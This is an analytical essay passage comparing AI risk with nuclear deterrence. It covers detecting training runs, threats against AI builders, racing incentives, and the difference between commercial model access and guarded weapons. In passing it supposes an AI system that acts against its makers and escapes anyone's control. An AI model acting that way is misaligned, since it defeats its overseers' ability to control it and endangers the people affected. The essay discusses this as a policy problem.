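Deterrence requires a state to know what its rivals are doing. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days of the first Soviet test, and seismometers can now detect quite small tests underground. A training run gives off no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A rival might therefore bomb a harmless data centre or fail to act until the dangerous system was finished. Spies might provide better information, as Hendrycks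 and his co-authors expect. Some nuclear programmes were hidden too. South Africa built six bombs without a full test and revealed them only in 1993, after it had dismantled them. But an AI project would probably be easier to hide than a series of nuclear tests.

An even greater difference is that a nuclear weapon does nothing until people use it or have an accident with it. Many American weapons have code locks, which only have to stop people, such as thieves and disloyal officers. Deterrence also works on people. A threat to destroy Moscow could restrain the Soviet government because Soviet leaders wanted the city to survive. An AI system that acted against its makers might not value any city, and it would not need a government's order to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly avoid this problem by proposing threats against the people who would build the system. If those people built it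 anyway, the threats would not restrain it.

Nuclear weapons protected the states that owned them, so each state had a reason to keep its own. An AI that nobody controls would protect no one, so no government has a reason to want one. This difference gives some support to Hinton. But each government may believe that only its rivals will lose control of their AI, and so still have a reason to race.

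The nuclear comparison can be right about how governments will act even if it is wrong about how AI will behave. Rival states might spy on, threaten and bargain with each other over AI much as they did over the bomb. Similarly, offices may well reorganise around AI as slowly as factories did around electricity, even if AI, unlike an electric motor, has aims.

A comparison can also be accurate about how dangerous a technology is but misleading about how institutions would control it. Even if an AI system could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon, the people in charge of it would be in a very different position. The United States government owned its nuclear weapons, kept them on guarded bases and never offered them for sale, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many customers as possible access to their models. Governments could change that by taking over the most dangerous systems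 or strictly limiting who may use them, but they could not rely on the arrangements that have kept nuclear weapons under guard since 1945.
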